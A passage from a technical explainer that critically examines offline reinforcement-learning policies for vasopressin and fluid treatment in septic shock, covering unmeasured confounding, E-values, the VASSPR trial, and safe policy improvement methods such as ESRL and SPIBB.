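This is unmeasured confounding, and the hidden cause is how quickly the team dealt with the infection. The OVISS data did not include the source of infection, laboratory findings about the microbe, or the time until doctors removed or drained the source. Murray and colleagues add that the choice of antibiotics was missing. Kalimouttou and colleagues list closer vigilance among the possible reasons for better outcomes, but a hospital that adopted the rule would give vasopressin earlier without its staff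 necessarily becoming more vigilant.

They measured how strong a hidden cause would have to be with an *E-value*, which VanderWeele and Ding introduced in 2017. It applies to a ratio of risks, so the first step is to convert the odds ratio. When an outcome is common, the square root of the odds ratio is a reasonable approximation, and $\sqrt{0.81}=0.90$. Because this is below 1, the next step is to invert it, which gives 1.11. Then

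$$E=RR+\sqrt{RR\,(RR-1)}=1.11+\sqrt{1.11\times0.11}\approx1.46$$

To explain away the whole result, a hidden cause that raises the risk of death by 46% would also have to be 46% more common when care departs from the rule. If either of these associations were weaker, the other would have to be stronger.

The E-value of 1.46 applies to the central estimate. A hospital should also ask how strong a hidden cause would have to be to make the result compatible with no benefit. That calculation uses the end of the interval closest to 1, which is 0.91. Its square root is 0.954, the inverse of that is 1.048, and the E-value is about 1.27. When the researchers added features of the hospital and the intensive care unit to the analysis of the Pittsburgh group, which supplied 6,251 of the external patients, the odds ratio was 0.87 with an interval from 0.75 to 1.01, which includes no benefit even without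 a hidden cause.

The E-value is a minimum, and a cause of exactly that strength is enough only in the worst case, when it is present every time care departs from the rule. With more ordinary numbers, the links have to be somewhat stronger. Suppose late drainage or late antibiotics raise the risk of death by 40%, and affect 60% of patients whose care departs from the rule and 45% of those whose care agrees with it. The distortion is

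$$\frac{1+0.4\times0.60}{1+0.4\times0.45}\approx1.05$$

which is just enough to bring the upper limit to 1. To account for the whole estimate, the delay could raise the risk by 70% and affect 55% and 35% of patients respectively. Doctors would have to judge whether gaps like these are plausible, but neither requires a very unusual hospital.

Some of this criticism may be too harsh. If the 0.81 describes deaths hour by hour, death in any one hour is rare, so the square root is unnecessary and the two E-values would be about 1.77 and 1.43. But the formula is for a single treatment decision, and here a hidden cause could have an influence every hour.

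A high E-value doesn't make a study more reliable. *Real-World Adherence to Vasopressin Use in Septic Shock* (De Nadal, 2026), a much smaller study than OVISS, followed 155 patients at a hospital whose protocol was to start vasopressin once norepinephrine reached 0.25 µg/kg/min. The odds of death were 2.27 times as high when doctors departed from the protocol, with an interval from 1.08 to 4.85. By the same method, the E-value is 2.4, well above that of OVISS, but the E-value for the lower limit is only 1.24.

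In de Nadal's data, starting the drug below the threshold counted as a departure from the rule. Of the patients who started early, 47% had a new irregular heartbeat, compared with 13% of those whose doctors withheld the drug above the threshold. Only about 19 patients started early, so this is weak evidence of harm. But the two studies favour different starting rules, and in each, patients whose care followed that study's rule died less often. Good care in general could explain both results.

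### Tests that should find nothing

Kalimouttou and colleagues also ran *falsification tests*, which check for an association where there shouldn't be one. If there is one, something is wrong with the data or the analysis.

In the first test, the outcome was whether a death fell in an odd-numbered or an even-numbered hour. Agreement with the rule was not clearly associated with this outcome (odds ratio 1.17, interval 0.94 to 1.44). The test can reveal some faults in the analysis, but it is a poor check for confounding. For example, a slow response to the infection would cause deaths in both odd and even hours, so the test would not detect it.

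The second test replaced the learned rule with one that starts vasopressin two hours after shock begins, whatever the patient's condition. The odds ratio was 1.10, with an interval from 0.94 to 1.30. This is better evidence, because watchful teams would presumably agree more often with a two-hour rule too. If their watchfulness explained the main result, this odds ratio should also be below 1. But the two-hour rule could harm patients who didn't need the drug, and that harm could cancel out the benefit of better care. The result also fits poorly with a favourable reading in CHEST Physician, that outcomes are better "when vasopressin is started earlier".

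An analysis of patients for whom the rule never recommended vasopressin found no clear association between agreement with the rule and death. This is also some evidence for the rule, since better care in general might have produced an association in these patients too.

The researchers then changed the set-up, and the result was much less stable. When they lowered the hourly discount factor from 0.99 to 0.95, the odds ratio rose to 0.91, with an interval from 0.79 to 1.11. That change cuts the weight of a reward 24 hours later from 79% to 29%. The association with mortality also lost statistical significance when the steps were two hours long, and again when each part of the reward had equal weight. Losing significance doesn't prove that the rule is useless, but a hospital has no strong reason to prefer one-hour steps to two-hour ones, or to value a fall in the organ-failure score at exactly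 three times a fall in lactate.

Murray and colleagues would have preferred lower discount factors, such as 0.5 to 0.7, and a reward in which the small gains could never outweigh a death. They also object to the simple rules that the learned rule beat. One started vasopressin only when norepinephrine passed 0.7 µg/kg/min, and another only if blood pressure was still below 65 mmHg 12 hours after shock began. Rules that wait so long are easy to beat, and they suggest thresholds of 0.25 µg/kg/min or six hours instead.

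### Bounds on the policy's value

The E-value applies to the odds ratio, so it doesn't show how far confounding could have moved the 31-point difference in value. To estimate this, a hospital can ask for the lowest and highest values consistent with the records, assuming that hidden causes influenced the doctors' choices by no more than a stated limit.

In Kallus and Zhou (2020), in *Confounding-Robust Policy Evaluation in Infinite-Horizon Reinforcement Learning*, a number $\Gamma$ sets this limit:

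$$\frac1\Gamma\;\le\;\frac{\pi_b(a\mid s,u)\,/\,(1-\pi_b(a\mid s,u))}{\pi_b(a\mid s)\,/\,(1-\pi_b(a\mid s))}\;\le\;\Gamma$$

The denominator is the odds that doctors take action $a$ in state $s$, estimated from the records. The numerator is the same odds when the hidden cause $u$ is also known. With $\Gamma=1$ the hidden cause has no effect on the odds, and with $\Gamma=2$ it can at most double or halve them.

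Take one state with 100 patients, 60 of whom survived. Doctors gave vasopressin to 20 of them, and 14 of those 20 survived. To evaluate a rule that gives vasopressin to everyone, importance sampling counts each treated patient five times and estimates survival at 70%, ten percentage points higher than under current care.

But doctors may have given the drug more readily to patients who looked likely to recover, for reasons they didn't record. At $\Gamma=1.5$, the recorded 20% chance of treatment could really have been anywhere from 14% to 27% for a given patient, so each patient's weight could lie between 3.7 and 7. In the worst case, the six who died each have a weight of 7 and stand for 42 of the 100 patients. That leaves 58 survivors, two fewer than under current care. The same calculation for other limits gives:

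| Assumed limit on confounding ($\Gamma$) | Lowest survival | Highest survival |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 70% |
| 1.25 | 64% | 75% |
| 1.5 | 58% | 78% |
| 2 | 46% | 82% |
| 3 | 33% | 86% |

The rule's advantage disappears at a $\Gamma$ of about 1.4. The records can't show whether the true confounding is above or below that, so doctors have to judge how strongly unrecorded impressions affect who gets the drug. The bounds also leave out sampling error, which is large with only 20 treated patients.

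Over a series of decisions the bounds can become useless, because the errors in the weights multiply. At $\Gamma=1.5$ a single weight in this example could be 1.4 times too small, but the product of the weights over ten such decisions could be 29 times too small. *Off-policy Policy Evaluation For Sequential Decisions Under Unobserved Confounding* (Namkoong et al., 2020) develops bounds for cases where the hidden cause affects only one of the decisions, so that the error doesn't multiply.

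Kallus and Zhou avoid the multiplication in another way. They estimate how much more often patients would be in each state under the policy than under the doctors, and search for the lowest and highest average reward consistent with the records and with $\Gamma$. The method requires that the process go on indefinitely and that past treatment not affect the hidden cause. A patient's income would meet the second condition, but a doctor's unrecorded sense that the patient is getting worse would not, because earlier doses influence it.

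The method was tested on two small simulated problems. In one, a hidden factor changed the probability of an action from one quarter to three quarters, although it appeared to be one half in the records. This corresponds to a $\Gamma$ of 3. With $\Gamma$ set to 3, the bounds contained the true value in every version tested, but a hospital would not know the correct $\Gamma$.

The number of decisions may matter more than the strength of the confounding. For a simplified linear model, *Confounding-Robust Fitted-Q-Iteration under Observed Markovian Marginals* (2023) shows that the worst-case error grows only with the logarithm of the assumed strength. The error grows at most in proportion to the number of decisions if the system is stable, but can grow exponentially if it is unstable. OVISS has up to 120 hourly decisions, in patients whose condition can deteriorate rapidly. Kallus and Zhou recommend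 using such bounds to help decide whether more data or a randomised trial is worth the cost, not to replace either.

### A trial of earlier vasopressin

Kalimouttou and colleagues support the rule with physiology as well as these records. They argue that septic shock leaves patients short of their own vasopressin, and that the drug may protect the kidneys and spare patients high doses of norepinephrine. The odds of needing a machine to replace kidney function were 0.47 times as high when care matched the rule as when it didn't.

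They also cite VASST, an earlier randomised trial. *Modulation of the Vasopressin System in Distributive and Cardiogenic Shock* reports that vasopressin did not improve overall survival among the trial's 778 patients, but that among those with less severe shock, 26.5% died within 28 days on vasopressin and 35.7% without it. The test for a difference in effect by severity gave a p-value of 0.10, so chance remains a reasonable explanation. Murray and colleagues find the mortality benefit in OVISS larger than they would expect, because pooled trials of vasopressin and similar drugs gave a relative risk of death of 0.95, with an interval from 0.87 to 1.04.

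A later trial, VASSPR, randomised the timing. Its 13 hospitals in Utah and Idaho each started with one of two policies, chosen at random, and alternated between them each month, so watchful teams treated patients under both (Peltan, Groat and colleagues, 2025, *Protocol and Statistical Analysis Plan for the Vasopressin for Septic Shock Pragmatic*). One policy recommended vasopressin once other vasopressors reached the equivalent of 0.1 µg/kg/min of norepinephrine, and the other recommended it once they reached 0.4.

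According to HealthDay's *Initiating Vasopressin at Lower Threshold Does Not Reduce Septic Shock Mortality* (2026), the trial enrolled 3,959 patients. Mortality at 28 days was 31.8% with the lower threshold and 33.0% with the higher one. Among patients whose treatment the policies were most likely to change, 68.0% got vasopressin with the lower threshold, after a median peak dose of 0.14, and 42.7% got it with the higher threshold, after a median peak dose of 0.34. Those doses are close to the 0.20 for the OVISS rule and the 0.37 for clinicians.

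If the two groups were equal in size, and ignoring the grouping of patients by hospital, the 95% interval for the change in mortality would run from about −4.1 to 1.7 percentage points. If the 0.81 were the effect of the rule, mortality would fall by 4.5 points from 33%, just outside that range. The comparison isn't quite fair, because the trial raised vasopressin use by 25 points in the patients most affected, while the OVISS rule would raise it by 56. A smaller benefit from the rule would be compatible with the trial.

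The median number of days without kidney replacement therapy was the same in both groups. This doesn't show whether earlier vasopressin protects the kidneys, because the median won't change if most patients never need the therapy. Europa Press' *Sepsis* reports slightly more shock caused by heart failure with the earlier start, and quotes Peltan's conclusion that doctors can safely wait to see whether a patient gets worse.

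VASSPR tested two dose thresholds, not the learned OVISS rule, which also considers lactate, organ failure and the time since shock began. A rule that picked out the right patients could still help where a blanket threshold doesn't. But the OVISS rule would give vasopressin to 87% of patients, most of whom never received it from their doctors, so it would mostly work by treating more people earlier. A hospital that wants to adopt the rule needs evidence that its choice of patients adds a benefit beyond that, and neither the 31 points nor the odds ratio of 0.81 provides that evidence.

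## Testing each decision against usual practice

The OVISS rule would start vasopressin in thousands of patients whose doctors never gave it, and a doctor using the rule can't tell which of those recommendations have strong evidence. Expert-Supervised Reinforcement Learning (ESRL), which Sonabend-W and colleagues proposed in 2020, checks the evidence for each departure from usual practice during training. In every state and time step, it compares the most promising action with the usual one, and keeps the usual one unless the records make it fairly certain that the other is better. The user sets the required level of certainty through a parameter, α.

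### Drawing many models from the same records

If ten of forty patients moved to state 300 after a certain dose, the AI Clinician's model set the probability of that move at exactly 25%. With only forty patients, the true probability could easily be 15% or 35%. ESRL accounts for this uncertainty. It starts from a *prior*, a distribution over possible models of how patients respond to treatment. It then uses the records to update the prior to a *posterior*, which gives more weight to models that fit the records well, and draws several hundred complete models from it. The draws should nearly agree where there are many records and differ widely where there are few.

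For moves between states, Sonabend-W and colleagues use a Dirichlet prior, which works like a group of imaginary patients added to the real ones. Suppose $n_j$ real patients and $c_j$ imaginary ones moved to state $j$ after some action. Each draw is then a full set of probabilities,

$$(p_1,\dots,p_S)\sim\text{Dirichlet}(c_1+n_1,\dots,c_S+n_S)$$

The average probability of moving to state $j$ across the draws is $(c_j+n_j)/(c+n)$, where $c$ and $n$ are the total numbers of imaginary and real patients. Rewards in the model follow a normal distribution, with a normal-gamma prior on its mean and variance. Both choices make the posterior easy to calculate and sample from.

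### From the draws to a recommendation

The value of a dose depends on later treatment, so ESRL works backwards from the last step of the episode. In draw $k$, the Q-value of action $a$ at step $t$ is

$$Q^{(k)}_t(s,a)=\bar R^{(k)}(s,a)+\sum_{s'}P^{(k)}(s'\mid s,a)\,Q^{(k)}_{t+1}\big(s',\mu^{\alpha}(s',t+1)\big)$$

Here $\bar R^{(k)}$ is the average immediate reward in that draw, and $\mu^\alpha$ is the policy ESRL has already determined for the later steps. There are no more rewards after the last step.

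The program divides the draws into two sets and uses the first to nominate a candidate. It finds the action with the highest Q-value in each draw, and the action that wins most often becomes the candidate, $\mu(s,t)$. It then uses the second set, $I_2$, to compare the candidate with the usual action, $\pi(s,t)$. The null hypothesis $H_0$ is that the candidate is no better than the usual action, and its estimated probability is the share of draws in which that is true:

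$$\hat P(H_0)=\frac{1}{|I_2|}\sum_{k\in I_2}\mathbf 1\Big[Q^{(k)}_t\big(s,\mu(s,t)\big)\le Q^{(k)}_t\big(s,\pi(s,t)\big)\Big]$$

$$\mu^\alpha(s,t)=\begin{cases}\mu(s,t)&\text{if }\hat P(H_0)<\alpha\\ \pi(s,t)&\text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

Suppose the program draws 500 models, and doctors usually give fluid alone to patients in some state. In the first 250 draws, fluid with a low dose of vasopressor has the highest Q-value 120 times, fluid alone 70 times, and various other treatments 60 times. The combination becomes the candidate because it ranks first most often, even though it does so in fewer than half the draws. In 20 of the other 250 draws, it is no better than fluid alone, so $\hat P(H_0)$ is 20/250, or 0.08. With α at 0.05, the policy stays with fluid alone, and with α at 0.10, it adds the vasopressor.

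Another 250 draws from the same posterior could easily have given a probability anywhere from 0.05 to 0.11, so the recommendation could change by chance. With 10,000 draws in the second set, the margin of error would be about half a percentage point. The code that Sonabend, Lu and colleagues released draws 250 models for training by default, so an even split leaves only 125 for the comparison.

In the original article's formula, rejecting $H_0$ means departing from usual practice, but the introduction and some later remarks reverse the null hypothesis, stating it as the claim that the alternative is better than the guideline. The researchers also sometimes call $\hat P(H_0)$ a p-value, but it is the chance that the alternative is no better, given the data and the prior. A p-value is the chance of seeing data at least this favourable to the alternative if it were no better.

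### What α controls

The policy always copies usual practice when α is 0 and practically always takes the candidate when α is 1. Sonabend-W and colleagues treat the second case as an offline version of posterior sampling, a trial-and-error learning method that draws one model per episode and acts on it.

In the example from the beginning, dose A had an estimated value of 0.62 from six records and dose B had 0.60 from 900. There was about a 45% chance that B was better. If B is the usual dose, ESRL keeps it at any α below 0.45. If both doses had 900 records and A's estimated value were 0.2 higher, almost no draw would favour B, and ESRL would switch to A.

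ESRL's α limits the chance that a change brings no improvement, but not how much harm it could do. Suppose a change has a 96% chance of raising survival by one percentage point and a 4% chance of lowering it by 30. It passes at an α of 0.05, although on average it would lower survival by about a quarter of a point. ESRL also requires the same certainty for an extra half litre of fluid as for a drug with serious side effects. A hospital could address both problems by asking for the average difference in outcome as well as the probability of improvement for each decision, and by setting a lower α for riskier treatments.

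Usual practice can also be hard to define. Sonabend-W and colleagues assume that each state and step has one standard action, and that doctors sometimes depart from it at random. But doctors treating sepsis may spread their choices over many doses. If the most common of 25 doses accounts for 30% of decisions, beating that dose doesn't show that the candidate is better than doctors' decisions overall.

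### A guarantee too weak to use

Sonabend-W and colleagues prove a limit on ESRL's *regret*, the value it loses compared with a version of itself that knows the true model. Over $T$ episodes of $\tau$ steps, with $S$ states and $A$ actions, the expected regret grows no faster than

$$\tau S\sqrt{A\,T\log(SAT)}$$

whatever the value of α. Dividing by $T$ gives the average loss per episode, which shrinks as the records grow. For their sepsis data, leaving out an unknown constant, the limit comes to about 2,160 per patient. Each of the ten steps has a reward between 0 and 1, so no policy could lose more than 10. The limit would fall to 10 at about 760 million patients.

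The comparison is with an ideal version of ESRL, so even a tight limit wouldn't show that the policy performs at least as well as the clinicians. The proof also assumes that the true model is a random draw from the chosen prior.

### Reading the distributions

For any decision, the program can plot the distributions of Q-values for several actions side by side. Sonabend-W and colleagues give two sepsis examples, each comparing the candidate, the doctors' choice and three other low doses. In a rarely seen state, the distributions are wide, and those for the candidate and the doctors' choice nearly coincide. A doctor could then reasonably pick the treatment with fewer side effects. In a common state, the distributions are narrow and far enough apart that ESRL departs from usual practice at every α the researchers tried.

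Unlike a bare recommendation, these plots show how strong the evidence is, but doctors could easily misread them. The reward is an organ-failure score, reversed and rescaled to between 0 and 1, so the plotted values don't measure survival. The two examples come from the seventh and eighth of ten four-hour steps, so their values cover at most the last 16 and 12 hours of organ function. The researchers picked the examples by hand to illustrate the idea, so the examples can't show how often a real decision would look this clear.

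Overlap between two distributions can also mislead. Two doses may lead to many of the same later states, so a draw that gives one a higher Q-value also gives the other a higher one. Across the draws, the candidate's Q-value might range from 2.0 to 3.0 and the usual dose's from 1.9 to 2.9, with the candidate ahead by about 0.1 in nearly every draw. The distributions would overlap almost completely, but the candidate would almost certainly be better. ESRL's test handles this correctly because it compares the two doses within each draw. A plot of the difference would serve a doctor better than a plot of the two distributions.

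The same draws can give a posterior for the value of a whole policy, with the middle 95% of the values as a credible interval. But Sonabend-W and colleagues' published procedure simulates only one episode in each drawn model. The average is still a sound estimate, but the spread includes differences between patients as well as uncertainty about the model. Their plot for sepsis has two peaks, which they attribute to organ failure being easier to control in one group of states than in another. That is variation among patients, which averages out in a policy's value.

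This also weakens the test of one policy against another. Suppose the true averages are 6.0 and 5.8, and individual patients vary with a standard deviation of 2. Even if every drawn model matched the truth exactly, comparing one simulated patient under each policy would put the better policy ahead only 53% of the time. The program could easily avoid this by calculating each policy's exact value in every drawn model, working backwards as it does for the Q-values.

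### A swimmer and 12,991 patients

Sonabend-W and colleagues first tested ESRL on Riverswim, a standard toy problem with six states in a row. In each of 20 steps, the agent swims left or right. Swimming left always succeeds and earns a reward of 0.005 at the far left. Swimming right, against the current, often fails, but at the far right it earns a reward of 1 with probability 0.6. The best policy earns about 2 per episode.

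To create the records, the researchers trained a policy over 10,000 episodes, then let it act with some random moves mixed in. They gave each offline method a few hundred episodes from this policy, tested the resulting policy on 10,000 new episodes, and repeated the experiment 50 times. When random moves were rare, the records contained few alternatives to the policy's usual choices, and the methods without a test generally failed. ESRL did well because it mostly copied the recorded policy. When random moves were common, ESRL found improvements, and so did two methods that build a model of the problem but don't test each decision.

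In one plotted decision, near the left bank and early in the episode, swimming left has the higher average Q-value, but the distributions are wide. The test therefore keeps the usual action, swimming right, which is the correct choice.

Riverswim favours a method that falls back on usual practice, because the policy that generated its data was already very good. The sepsis data were a harder test for ESRL. They came from MIMIC-III and contained 12,991 episodes of ten steps each. The researchers used 46 variables to sort patients into 1,000 clusters, divided fluid and vasopressor doses into 25 actions, and trained on 80% of the episodes.

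No method improved on the doctors. Three standard learning methods produced policies with much lower estimated values, while ESRL's policy stayed very close to the doctors' decisions and scored about the same. The training data contained roughly 104,000 decisions spread over 25,000 combinations of state and action, or about four per combination, so staying close to the doctors was probably right. A hospital that adopted ESRL's policy would avoid the damage the other policies might do but would have little reason to expect better care.

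### The reviewers' objections

Four reviewers assessed the work of Sonabend-W and colleagues for NeurIPS, the machine-learning conference that published it. The researchers answered them in a reply that NeurIPS made public. The article's final version carries out only part of what they promised:

| Objection | Reply | Final version |
|---|---|---|
| The same draws seem to choose and test the candidate, so the method only counts how often it agrees with the expert | A misprint caused the confusion, and separate sets do the two jobs | Describes two separate sets, but one sentence still assigns both jobs to the same one |
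| The definition of regret leaves out a sum over episodes, so the limit is trivially true | General promise to correct errors and notation | The proof has the sum, but the definition still lacks it |
| ESRL should face imitation of the experts, ensembles and other offline methods | Results for four more methods | The main experiments still use only the original, weaker comparisons |
| The test problems are too simple | Results on two more, Taxi and FrozenLake, to follow in the appendix | No results for either |
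| The value estimates face only importance sampling | Two model-based comparisons added | The figure still shows only importance sampling |

According to the reply, of the four extra methods, plain imitation of the recorded policy did well on Riverswim but not on the sepsis data, where two other offline methods did better. One of these, batch-constrained Q-learning, considers only actions that resemble those in the records. ESRL also tends to follow the clinicians, so it is unclear how much the test itself adds to simply staying close to the records.

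One reviewer called it a strong assumption that the prior matches the distribution of the true model. The researchers agreed but replied that the posterior depends less on the prior as data accumulate. The reviewer who had raised the first two objections in the table was satisfied with the explanation of how the method chooses between actions, though not with its presentation. NeurIPS accepted the article on the understanding that Sonabend-W and colleagues would address this reviewer's concerns, or at least discuss them as a limitation in the conclusion, but the conclusion doesn't mention them.

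### When a small probability misleads

Doubts about the prior matter less when each combination of state and action has hundreds of records. In the sepsis data, the average combination had about four, and a patient could move to any of 1,000 states. If the prior adds one imaginary record for each possible next state, the 1,000 imaginary records outweigh the four real ones.

A heavy prior can even reverse the recommendation. Suppose that very sick patients in one state move to states with an average value of 0.40 after either the usual dose, which has 900 records, or a rare dose, which has six. Across all 1,000 states, the average value is 0.60, with a standard deviation of 0.2. If the prior for each dose adds one imaginary patient moving to each state, nearly every draw puts the rare dose at about 0.60, because almost all its patients are imaginary and spread evenly across the states. The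 usual dose comes out at about 0.51. The probability that the rare dose is no better is then practically zero, so ESRL switches to it at any sensible α, although the two doses did equally well in the records.

If the prior adds only a thousandth of a patient per state (one patient in total), the draws for the rare dose spread widely around 0.43. The probability that the rare dose is no better than the usual one rises to about 35%, and ESRL keeps the usual dose. So rare actions have wide distributions, as ESRL requires, only if the prior is light. ESRL hardly departed from the clinicians in the sepsis data, so its prior probably didn't cause this error there. But an adopter should ask for the exact settings and the results under a second prior.

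A light prior does too little to correct for lucky results in small samples. Suppose the usual dose has 900 records and a true value of 0.60, while each of the other 24 doses has six records and a true value of 0.50. Outcomes have a standard deviation of 0.4. In about a quarter of such states, at least one of the 24 will pass by chance at an α of 0.05. Using separate draws to choose and test the candidate doesn't prevent this, because both sets of draws come from the same six patients. A prior under which doses in the same state tend to have similar effects would help by pulling extreme estimates towards the estimate for the usual dose.

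With 1,000 states and ten steps, ESRL runs 10,000 of these tests. If the model and the prior were right, the number of tests wouldn't matter much. A policy that departed from usual practice in 2,000 cases, with an average $\hat P(H_0)$ of 0.03, would contain about 60 changes that were no better than what they replaced, and a hospital could decide whether to accept that. If the prior is wrong, the true number could be far larger.

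The probabilities also leave out uncertainty about whether the 1,000 clusters make sense. ESRL needs discrete states, so developers must first group continuous measurements into clusters. In the earlier example, one state mixed 100 mildly ill patients with 100 severely ill ones, and a drug that helped the severely ill looked harmful. From those 200 records, ESRL would put the probability that withholding the drug is no better far below 0.001, and would therefore stop a useful treatment. Developers should repeat the analysis with different clusters and report which departures from usual practice remain.

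If the charts don't record how ill patients are, no choice of clusters can separate the sicker patients from the less sick. ESRL departs from usual practice most readily where doctors disagree, but doctors often treat patients with identical charts differently because they have noticed something that isn't in the chart. Confidence in the test's result can therefore be highest where unmeasured confounding is most likely, and more records would raise it further.

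### Returning to usual practice by counting

*Safe Policy Improvement with Baseline Bootstrapping* (Laroche, Trichelair and Tachet des Combes, 2017) introduced a simpler rule, known as SPIBB. It starts from a baseline policy, here the clinicians' own, and shifts probability only among actions with at least a set number of records in a given state. Golivand Darvishvand and colleagues took this approach for children on heart-lung support.

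ESRL and SPIBB can disagree about identical evidence. In the table, the usual dose has an estimated value of 0.60 from 900 records, outcomes have a standard deviation of 0.4, and ESRL's prior is light:

| Records of the candidate | Estimated value | Probability it is no better | ESRL with α = 0.05 | SPIBB with a threshold of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.62 | 0.45 | Usual dose | Usual dose |
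| 6 | 0.90 | 0.03 | Candidate | Usual dose |
| 30 | 0.62 | 0.39 | Usual dose | Candidate |
| 900 | 0.62 | 0.14 | Usual dose | Candidate |
| 900 | 0.65 | 0.004 | Candidate | Candidate |

SPIBB does not account for how much better a new treatment appears than the usual one, so it will change treatment for a difference that could easily be due to chance. ESRL will change treatment based on six patients if they did well enough. For life-threatening decisions, it would be sensible to require both a minimum number of different patients and a low probability that the new treatment is no better than the usual one.

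Unlike ESRL's theory, the theorem behind SPIBB compares the new policy with the baseline. With probability at least $1-\delta$,

$$V(\pi)-V(\pi_b)\;\ge\;\hat V(\pi)-\hat V(\pi_b)-\frac{4V_{\max}}{1-\gamma}\sqrt{\frac{2}{N}\log\frac{2SA\,2^{S}}{\delta}}$$

where $N$ is the threshold, $V_{\max}$ is the largest possible size of a policy's value, and the estimates $\hat V$ come from the model fitted to the records. The true gain is at least the estimated gain minus a margin. Unfortunately, the margin is enormous. With the AI Clinician's 750 states and 25 actions, a discount factor of 0.99, a confidence of 95% and values of at most 1, a margin of 0.05 requires about 68 billion records for every action that the policy may change. *More for Less* (2023) points out that the required threshold grows roughly in proportion to the size of the problem. Researchers are still working on cheaper guarantees,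 for example in *Data-Efficient Safe Policy Improvement Using Parametric Structure* (2025).

In simulations, far smaller thresholds were enough. Laroche and colleagues generated 100,000 datasets for a small grid in which the baseline scored 0.4 and the best policy 0.6. Ordinary learning improved on the baseline on average but fairly often produced disastrous policies, sometimes even from large datasets, because a few actions still had only one or two records. With a threshold of 20, SPIBB stayed safe even in the worst 1% of runs and came close to the best policy with many records.

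The benefit depended on how good the baseline was. On random problems with a very good baseline, SPIBB was the only method whose worst runs stayed acceptably close to it. With a poor baseline and few records, SPIBB was too cautious, and ordinary learning did better. Intensive care is presumably closer to the first case, which is a reason to prefer caution there. A hospital has to estimate the baseline from its records, and *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that the approach allows this.

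A fixed threshold treats nine records as nothing and ten as enough. *Safe Policy Improvement with Soft Baseline Bootstrapping* (2019) permits small changes for uncertain actions instead. It gives each action an error $e(s,a)$ that shrinks with more records, and sets a limit on the total change in each state:

$$\sum_a e(s,a)\,\big|\pi(a\mid s)-\pi_b(a\mid s)\big|\le\epsilon$$

If the error is 0.5 for a rare dose and 0.05 for the usual one, a limit of 0.1 lets the policy move up to 18% of its probability from the usual dose to the rare one. A hospital following the policy would give the rare dose to as many as 18% of such patients, chosen at random. A committee might reasonably regard that as an experiment that needs the patients' consent.

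*Multi-Objective SPIBB* (Satija, Pineau and colleagues, 2021) extended this version to several rewards and applied it to sepsis treatment. The user chooses how to weigh the rewards, but the policy must also do at least as well as the baseline on each one, up to a stated error. If a hospital listed survival, organ function and vasopressor use as separate rewards, a badly chosen weight could no longer lead to a policy that gives up survival to reduce vasopressor use.

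These rules restrict decisions one at a time, whereas a hospital adopts the whole policy. Laroche and colleagues start from a stricter criterion, which requires the policy as a whole to be no more than a small amount $\zeta$ worse than the baseline with high posterior probability:

$$P\big(V_M(\pi)\ge V_M(\pi_b)-\zeta\;\big|\;\text{records}\big)\ge 1-\delta$$

The best policy that meets this condition is too hard to compute, so the rule based on counts is used instead. Checking a finished policy is much easier. Developers can draw 1,000 fresh models from ESRL's posterior and calculate the values of the learned policy and the baseline in each. If the learned policy meets the condition in 930 of them, the estimated probability that it meets the condition is 0.93. The baseline in this check can include the full mixture of doses that clinicians gave, so nobody has to name a single usual action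 for each state.

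## Other measures of certainty for a decision, and how to act on them

ESRL relies on counts of patients in each state. A neural network can use the measurements without sorting patients into groups, but developers then have no counts and need another way to judge how much to trust a Q-value.

### Several networks in place of one

The usual method is an *ensemble*, a set of networks trained to estimate the same Q-values. In a *deep ensemble*, the networks learn from the same records and differ only in their random starting weights. Training brings their estimates together where the records contain many similar decisions, but where there are few, the estimates still depend on the starting weights and so spread out. *Bootstrapped training* also gives each network its own random resample of the patients, so the spread includes some of the uncertainty due to which patients happened to be in the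 records.

Suppose five networks estimate the value of action A at 0.9, 0.5, 0.7, 0.4 and 0.6. These estimates average 0.62, with a standard deviation of 0.19. For action B, the average is 0.60 and the standard deviation is 0.01. The standard deviation is a rough measure of epistemic uncertainty, since more records of A would normally bring its five estimates closer together. It can't detect an error that all the networks share, such as one caused by unmeasured confounding.

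Each extra network also needs computing time. In *Why So Pessimistic?*, Ghasemipour, Gu and Nachum (2022) found that training ran at 64% of the single-network speed with four networks and at 11% with 64.

*Dropout* needs only one network. At each training step, the program switches off a random share of the network's units. If it keeps doing this after training and runs the same patient's data through the network 100 times, it gets 100 slightly different Q-values, and their spread again serves as a measure of epistemic uncertainty. This measure can fail badly because the spread doesn't necessarily shrink with more training data. Suppose a Q-value of 0.60 is the sum of 100 equal contributions, and each run drops every contribution with a 10% chance and scales up the rest. If training on six records and training on 900 produce the same weights, the standard deviation will be 0.02 in both cases.

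*Uncertainty-Aware Rank-One MIMO Q Network Framework for Accelerated Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Nguyen, Luu and colleagues, 2024) lists scores for several methods on 15 sets of simulated control data, where 100 is expert performance. A method that uses dropout to weight its updates averaged 50, compared with 39 for the method it builds on and 67 for one that penalizes all unfamiliar actions equally. These scores measure policy performance, so they don't show whether the dropout spread was widest where the Q-values were most wrong.

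### The spread of outcomes

*Distributional* methods learn how outcomes vary around their average, which is called aleatoric uncertainty. One common version divides the range of possible total reward into 51 evenly spaced values and learns the probability of each. For a very sick patient, it might put 70% of the probability near survival and 30% near death. The method adds little computation, because only the last layer of the network has to be larger. But a distribution learned from six patients can look just as smooth as one learned from 900, so a doctor can't use it to judge how good the evidence is.

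Even two perfect distributions, one for each action, would leave out something a doctor might want to know. Li, Wu and Shi (2026), in *Counterfactually Safe Reinforcement Learning*, give an example of four patients who can have surgery or medication at each of two steps. Surgery at both steps has the highest total outcome, 30, but half the time it leaves a patient worse off than medication would have. Surgery at only the first step has a total of 29 and halves that harm rate. For normally distributed outcomes, the share of patients whom A harms compared with B is

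$$\Phi\left(\frac{r_B-r_A}{\sqrt{\sigma_A^2+\sigma_B^2-2\rho\,\sigma_A\sigma_B}}\right)$$

Here $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution, $r$ and $\sigma$ are the average and standard deviation of the outcome under each action, and $\rho$ is the correlation between the outcomes a patient would have under A and under B. Suppose A is half a point better on average and both standard deviations are one point. If $\rho$ is 0.9, A harms 13% of patients, and if $\rho$ is 0, it harms 36%. No patient gets both treatments at once, so we can't estimate $\rho$ from records. Li and colleagues recommend repeating the calculation for a range of plausible values of $\rho$.

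### How pessimism hides the doubt it uses

Ensembles in offline reinforcement learning mostly serve to make a policy cautious. A typical rule subtracts a multiple $k$ of the standard deviation from the average and picks the action with the highest result:

$$Q_{\text{low}}(s,a)=\operatorname{mean}_i Q_i(s,a)-k\,\operatorname{SD}_i Q_i(s,a)$$

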